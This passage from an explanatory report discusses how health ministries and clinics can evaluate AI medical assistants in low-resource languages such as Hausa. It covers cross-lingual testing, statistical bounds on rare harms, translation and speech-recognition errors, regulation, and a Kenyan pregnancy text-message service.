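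Language seems to matter less for the strongest models, though the evidence from African languages is thin. The four tuberculosis answers in Hausa and the unpaired results in Kinyarwanda both suggest small losses. Local context may be just as important for these models. In the Kenyan study, they handled it well when the prompt specified that they were advising a nurse in Kenya, but a patient may not think to mention the country.

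Local knowledge also varies between models. In Japanese, Claude Sonnet 5.5 met 68% of the Japan-specific criteria and 69% of the accuracy criteria overall. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, met 21% and 35%. Further training on Japanese text raised the share of Japan-specific criteria that Qwen met by 17 percentage points. This suggests that language and local context aren't fully separable, because text in a language often contains medical knowledge from the places where people speak it. A model trained on little Hausa text may therefore lack both command of the language and knowledge of local medicine.

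The language of a question is a poor guide to where the patient is. Hausa speakers live in Niger as well as Nigeria, and a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Buenos Aires or rural Mexico, as Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. Most multilingual medical tests treat any difference between answers in different languages as an error. That makes sense for questions about how a drug works, but less for questions about screening schedules or which clinic to visit. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Medical staff and language-technology researchers were divided on whether answers should be the same in every language or adapt to local culture, while anthropologists favoured adaptation.

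Evaluators can avoid much of this ambiguity by naming the country in the question. They could ask in both English and Hausa about the same feverish child, once in Nigeria and once in Niger, and grade each answer against the named country's guidelines. A difference between the English and Hausa answers for Nigeria would be due to language. If the model gave Nigerian advice for the child in Niger in both languages, it would be failing to adapt its advice to the country.

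## Deciding whether an assistant is reliable enough for a clinic

A clinic can only judge whether one system is reliable enough in one language, for one task and with one group of users, not whether it is safe in general. A Nigerian health ministry, for example, might want to support the claim that the current version of an assistant can answer parents' text messages in Hausa about a child's fever, following Nigerian guidelines, with a nurse on duty for emergencies. If the developer updates the model, or the ministry extends the service to pregnancy, the ministry has to check the claim again.

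### Evidence for each part of the claim

| Part of the claim | Evidence that bears on it | What English evidence can add |
|---|---|---|
| This system | Tests of the exact version, with its instructions, filters and any compression | Reusable for features that don't depend on language, such as data security |
| This language | The same questions in English and Hausa, graded by people who know both | Needed for the comparison, but can't replace the Hausa test |
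| This task | Clinicians' grades under local guidelines, with emergencies counted separately | Reusable for medical knowledge if the paired test finds little difference |
| These users | Real messages from parents, including misspelled and incomplete ones | Little, because people who write in English may ask different things |

English results are most useful for ruling assistants out. If an assistant gets malaria treatment wrong in English, there is little point in paying Hausa-speaking clinicians to grade its Hausa answers. An assistant that does well in English still needs to be tested in Hausa, since the small models that Gabriel and colleagues tested did fairly well in English but badly in Hausa on all three diseases.

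In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same 30 patient cases in English and Polish. GPT-5 averaged 19.23 out of 24 in English and 19.25 in Polish, with a margin of error of about two points on the difference. A Polish hospital could therefore make some use of English studies of GPT-5's diagnostic reasoning. Qwen2.5 72B scored 6.7 points lower in Polish, so English studies of that model would mislead the hospital. Polish has plenty of text for training models, so GPT-5's Polish result doesn't show how well it would do in a low-resource language such as Hausa.

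### Failures that should block use

In the Polish study, only one of the 24 points for each case was for correctly judging whether the patient needed hospital care. A model could get that wrong every time and still score 96%. The scoring suits a study meant to compare diagnostic reasoning, but a clinic that relied on the total score could approve a dangerous assistant.

*Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes "non-compensatory" safety gates, which are requirements an assistant must meet however well it does elsewhere. Before testing begins, evaluators state the intended use, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. In the paper's hypothetical case, a Somali-language assistant follows up patients after surgery, and missing a warning sign keeps it out of use even if its average score is good.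 Nobody has tested the framework yet, but the reasoning behind the gates is sound. If an assistant wrongly reassures a mother whose baby has meningitis, its correct answers to a thousand questions about diet don't help her, and she can't tell that the reassurance is wrong.

For the fever service, the critical failures would include missing an emergency, recommending a dangerous dose and advising a parent to stop a necessary treatment. No test could show that the rate of any of these failures is exactly zero, so the ministry has to set a maximum rate for each one in advance.

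The limit for missed emergencies also depends on how many false alarms the staff can handle. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, describe an Indian system that answers high-risk messages with templates written by experts. On a 150-item test, it caught 86.7% of emergencies and missed about two in every 15. Only some of the items were emergencies, so the margin of error is more than five percentage points either way. The paper also reports unnecessary escalations. A clinic needs both figures, because an assistant could catch every emergency by sending every message to a nurse.

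### How many tests are enough

Suppose an assistant gives no harmful answers in 60 tests. If its true rate of harmful answers were 5%, the chance of 60 clean answers in a row would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. A rate much above 5% is therefore unlikely, but a rate of 2% would produce a clean run about 30% of the time. The usual 95% bound after *n* clean tests is:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

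| Tests without a harmful answer | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One harmful answer in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%. Getting back to 1% would then take about 475 tests in total, with no more harmful answers.

These bounds hold only if the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask and the graders catch every harmful answer. If the graders catch only half of the harmful answers, as the model judge did for one model in the safety institutes' Japanese test, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% after 300 tests with no harmful answers detected. Ten rewordings of one question also don't count as ten independent tests.

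Emergencies need a separate count. If 7% of messages are urgent, a random sample of 300 has about 21 emergencies, and an assistant that catches all 21 could still miss as many as 13% of emergencies in general. To lower that limit to 1%, the ministry would have to collect about 300 emergency messages in Hausa, and the assistant would have to catch them all.

### Translating into English and back

An assistant that is weak in Hausa may do better if a program translates the question into English and the answer back into Hausa. Suppose the program translates 95% of questions correctly, the assistant answers 90% of those well, and the program translates 95% of the good answers correctly:

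0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81

About 81% of parents would then get a good answer. This estimate assumes that any translation error spoils the answer, which is too pessimistic because a model can often interpret a clumsy sentence correctly. It also assumes that the steps fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same difficult questions, the failures overlap and the overall figure is higher than 81%, but those questions may also be the dangerous ones.

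The alternative is to ask in Hausa directly. If that gives good answers to 85% of questions, each translation step would have to be right more than 97% of the time for translation to do better. The strongest models scored less than about five points lower in Swahili than in English on medical exams, so translation can improve their answers only slightly. It can help more with a small offline model, or a language with almost no text.

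The direct comparisons fit this pattern only loosely. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) built a translation system for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada with very little text online. Translating general-knowledge questions into English first raised accuracy by 14.6% for GPT-4o and 11.5% for the newer GPT-5. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) found that translation raised a Llama model's fact-checking accuracy in Romanian from 18% to 51%, still well below its 80% in English, while a Qwen model gained only eight points.

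Translation can also lower scores. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), GPT and Gemini models consistently answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation. The paper suggests that English does well in other studies because English texts document general knowledge more fully, not because models reason better in English. If so, translation would help least with local matters such as the names of traditional remedies. *How and Where to Translate?* (2025) concludes from earlier work that the best approach depends on the task, the language, the translation quality and the model. None of these comparisons tested medical advice, so a clinic would have to test its own questions both in the original language and in English translation.

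### Medical mistranslations

*Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented errors. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Amharic and 500 into Tigrinya, two languages of the Horn of Africa. Half the sentences came from World Health Organization (WHO) pages and half from an American hospital's discharge summaries. Native speakers rated the translations, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

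| English | Meaning of the translation | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Insecticide | Tigrinya |
| Smallpox | Syphilis | Tigrinya |
| Gonorrhea | Diabetes | Tigrinya |
| Seizure | Erosion | Amharic |
| Wean down this medication | Cut off breasts | Amharic |
| Take oral amoxicillin 500mg | Take oral 500mg, with no drug named | Amharic |

In one Tigrinya translation, a patient was told that the hospital had given them insecticide through a drip and was sending them home with more to take by mouth.

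The raters judged that translations of 46.6% of the discharge sentences and 38.5% of the general health sentences failed to preserve the meaning. Nigatu and colleagues deliberately chose sentences likely to show a wide range of errors, so these rates do not represent everyday use. The examples are more informative than the percentages. The program consistently translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide", so a service that relied on it would endanger nearly everyone who needed advice about antibiotics, even if its average accuracy were high.

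Two remedies helped with some sentences. The program had translated "5 pounds" as "5 kilograms", and rewording the English first changed this to "2.27 kgs". Translating through Arabic resolved some ambiguous words. Neither remedy corrected the translation of "antibiotic". The rewording model also added details that weren't in the original, in one case describing a patient's "stump" as part of a hand. Nigatu and colleagues suggest collecting correct translations of medical terms to improve the translation model. A clinic could use such a list now to check its own service.

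Newer models may translate much better. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 medical documents into eight languages. They checked the translations by back-translation, and the average similarity to the original was 0.952 out of 1 for low-resource languages and 0.948 for high-resource languages.

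That is encouraging for leaflets, but it doesn't show that the models are reliable enough to answer patients. No bilingual clinician graded the translations, and the average similarity could be above 0.9 even if one translation dropped a "not". The low-resource languages were Tagalog and Haitian Creole, and the originals were carefully edited English documents. A parent's hurried message in Hausa is harder to translate, and it has to be translated into English rather than from it.

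### Spoken questions

Many patients would rather speak than type, or can't read. A speech recognition program then has to turn the recording into text before the assistant can answer. Researchers measure its mistakes with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested speech recognition in African languages, mostly on unscripted speech. The table gives word error rates, as percentages, for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and for Sahara-v2, a program made for African speech.

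| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Sahara-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Zulu | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| Hausa | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| Yoruba | 29.6 | 27.1 |
| Igbo | 42.5 | 28.7 |
| Average of 14 languages | 32.1 | 23.8 |

At these rates, a 15-word message would contain about one error in Swahili and four in Hausa. Sahara's overall lead needs an independent check because Awobade and colleagues work for the company that makes Sahara. They also looked for faulty recordings among those their best model handled worst, which may have removed some of its failures from the test.

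In sentences containing numbers, the word error rate was 20.3% for Sahara and 31.1% for Gemini. This rate counts errors in every word of those sentences, so it doesn't measure how often a program transcribed the number itself incorrectly. A clinic would need to test that directly for ages, weights and doses.

Switching to English doesn't remove the problem. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found average word error rates above 40% for most systems on medical speech in African-accented English.

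Speech recognition adds another step. If 90% of recordings are transcribed without an error that changes the medical meaning, the 81% in the translation example falls to 73%. Evaluators can record real users, run the whole service on the recordings and have clinicians grade the final answers, which avoids guessing the error rate at each step. Hussein's framework also covers whether patients understand the spoken reply and can act on it.

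### A pregnancy chatbot in Kenya

PROMPTS, a free text-message service run by the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health, shows how an operator can limit what the AI decides. It serves women who attend public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties, in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi mixture of the two. According to WXXI News' *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), it receives 15,000 questions a day. The system flags about 7% as potentially urgent and sends them straight to a nurse, who answers without AI and can read the woman's earlier questions and call her. IDRC, a Canadian international development agency, says the system automatically answers simple questions, such as what to eat during pregnancy.

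In early 2022, the service received 3,000 questions a day, and staff approved each reply the AI prepared before sending it, according to Pulse Kenya's *SMS service launched to help expectant women*. Even at one minute per message, checking today's 15,000 messages a day would take 250 hours, while the team's 18 nurses could work 144 hours if all of them did an eight-hour shift every day. The nurses now audit the quality of answers instead.

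The volume also means that even a low error rate matters. If the AI answered everything it didn't send to a nurse, a harm rate of 1% would mean about 140 harmful answers a day, and 0.1% would still mean 14.

The most dangerous mistake is treating an urgent message as routine, because that message never joins the nurses' queue. In the WXXI News report, the AI policy researcher Javaid Iqbal Sofi asks whether anyone would catch such a mistake, and how quickly. Jacaranda's technology director told the Rockefeller Foundation that the model classifies questions by type and urgency with 90 to 93% accuracy, but this doesn't answer Sofi's question. If 7% of messages are urgent, a program that never flagged any would judge urgency correctly 93% of the time. The relevant figure is the share of urgent messages the system misses, which nurses could estimate by rereading a random sample of the messages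 it treated as routine.

Researchers working with Jacaranda have also run a randomised evaluation of how PROMPTS affects women's knowledge and behaviour, described in Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*. These outcomes are closer to what a ministry cares about than a test score is, but the study evaluates reminders, nurses and automatic answers together, so it can't show how accurate the automatic answers are. It also can't show how well the versions Jacaranda has since built for Hausa and Twi speakers work, because the language, users and local medical advice all differ.

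### What official rules require

Official rules on language deal mainly with access and documents. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires healthcare organisations to provide language services, as Anyaegbuna and colleagues note. The 2024 federal rule under that section requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when accuracy is essential. An American hospital that relied on unreviewed machine translation for dosing advice would have trouble meeting that standard.

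The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to supply instructions and labels in the official languages that each member state chooses. Translating the manual satisfies this requirement but doesn't show that the device works well in that language. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain jointly called for test data that represent the intended patients, for example in age, gender, sex, race and ethnicity. In its 2024 guidance on large models in health care, the WHO recommends independent audits after release, with results broken down by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. A health ministry could reasonably extend both recommendations to language, but it would have to write that requirement itself.

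### Waiting, or starting with a smaller role

Orembo's (2026) opinion piece, *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, gives a reason to wait. A model can pass every safety test of the leading institutes and still cause harm in a place where nobody tested it. Many safety rules also assume that courts, regulators and journalists will expose failures. Where those institutions are weaker, a harmful assistant may stay in use longer, and the people it harms may have no remedy. Orembo calls for more African testing capacity rather than a ban, but the concern applies directly to an assistant that has no Hausa test results.

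Delaying the use of an assistant can also harm patients. About 6,000 women die in Kenya each year from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth, and WXXI News reports that almost a third of these deaths are thought to involve delays in seeking care. Jacaranda's director of programs says that mothers and newborns would have more complications without PROMPTS. Jacaranda runs PROMPTS and so has an interest in saying this, but human help is scarce even in rich countries. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* reports that US hospitals rarely translate discharge instructions in time for patients who prefer another language.

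Which argument is stronger depends on what people would do without the assistant. Take an invented example of 100 women with a danger sign, 60 of whom would go to a clinic anyway. Suppose that a correct warning persuades half of the other 40 to go, and false reassurance keeps half of the 60 at home. If the assistant catches a share *r* of the emergencies:

change in women reaching care = 20*r* − 30(1 − *r*)

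The assistant does more good than harm only if it catches more than 60% of the emergencies. If 30 of the women would have gone anyway, the break-even point falls to 30%. A weak assistant can therefore help where people have almost no access to advice but do harm where they have some. Breaking even is still a poor standard for approval, since a nurse on the telephone might do far better.

A ministry also has choices between full use and none.

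| What the Hausa tests show | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| The assistant misses too many emergencies | Keep it away from patients' messages |
| It catches emergencies, but its advice is often wrong | Use it to sort messages, and have people write the replies |
| Its advice is good, but there are too few tests to bound rare harms | Let it draft replies, and have a nurse approve each one |
| It also stays within the limits for rare harms | Let it answer the tested topics automatically, with regular audits |

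Having nurses approve the assistant's drafts protects patients and also produces the missing evidence. At 100 messages a day, a clinic would have 3,000 checked answers in a month. If none were harmful, the true rate of harmful answers would plausibly be at most about 0.1%. Nurses who see hundreds of good drafts in a row may start approving them without reading closely, so the clinic should occasionally add a draft it knows is wrong and record whether the nurse stops it.
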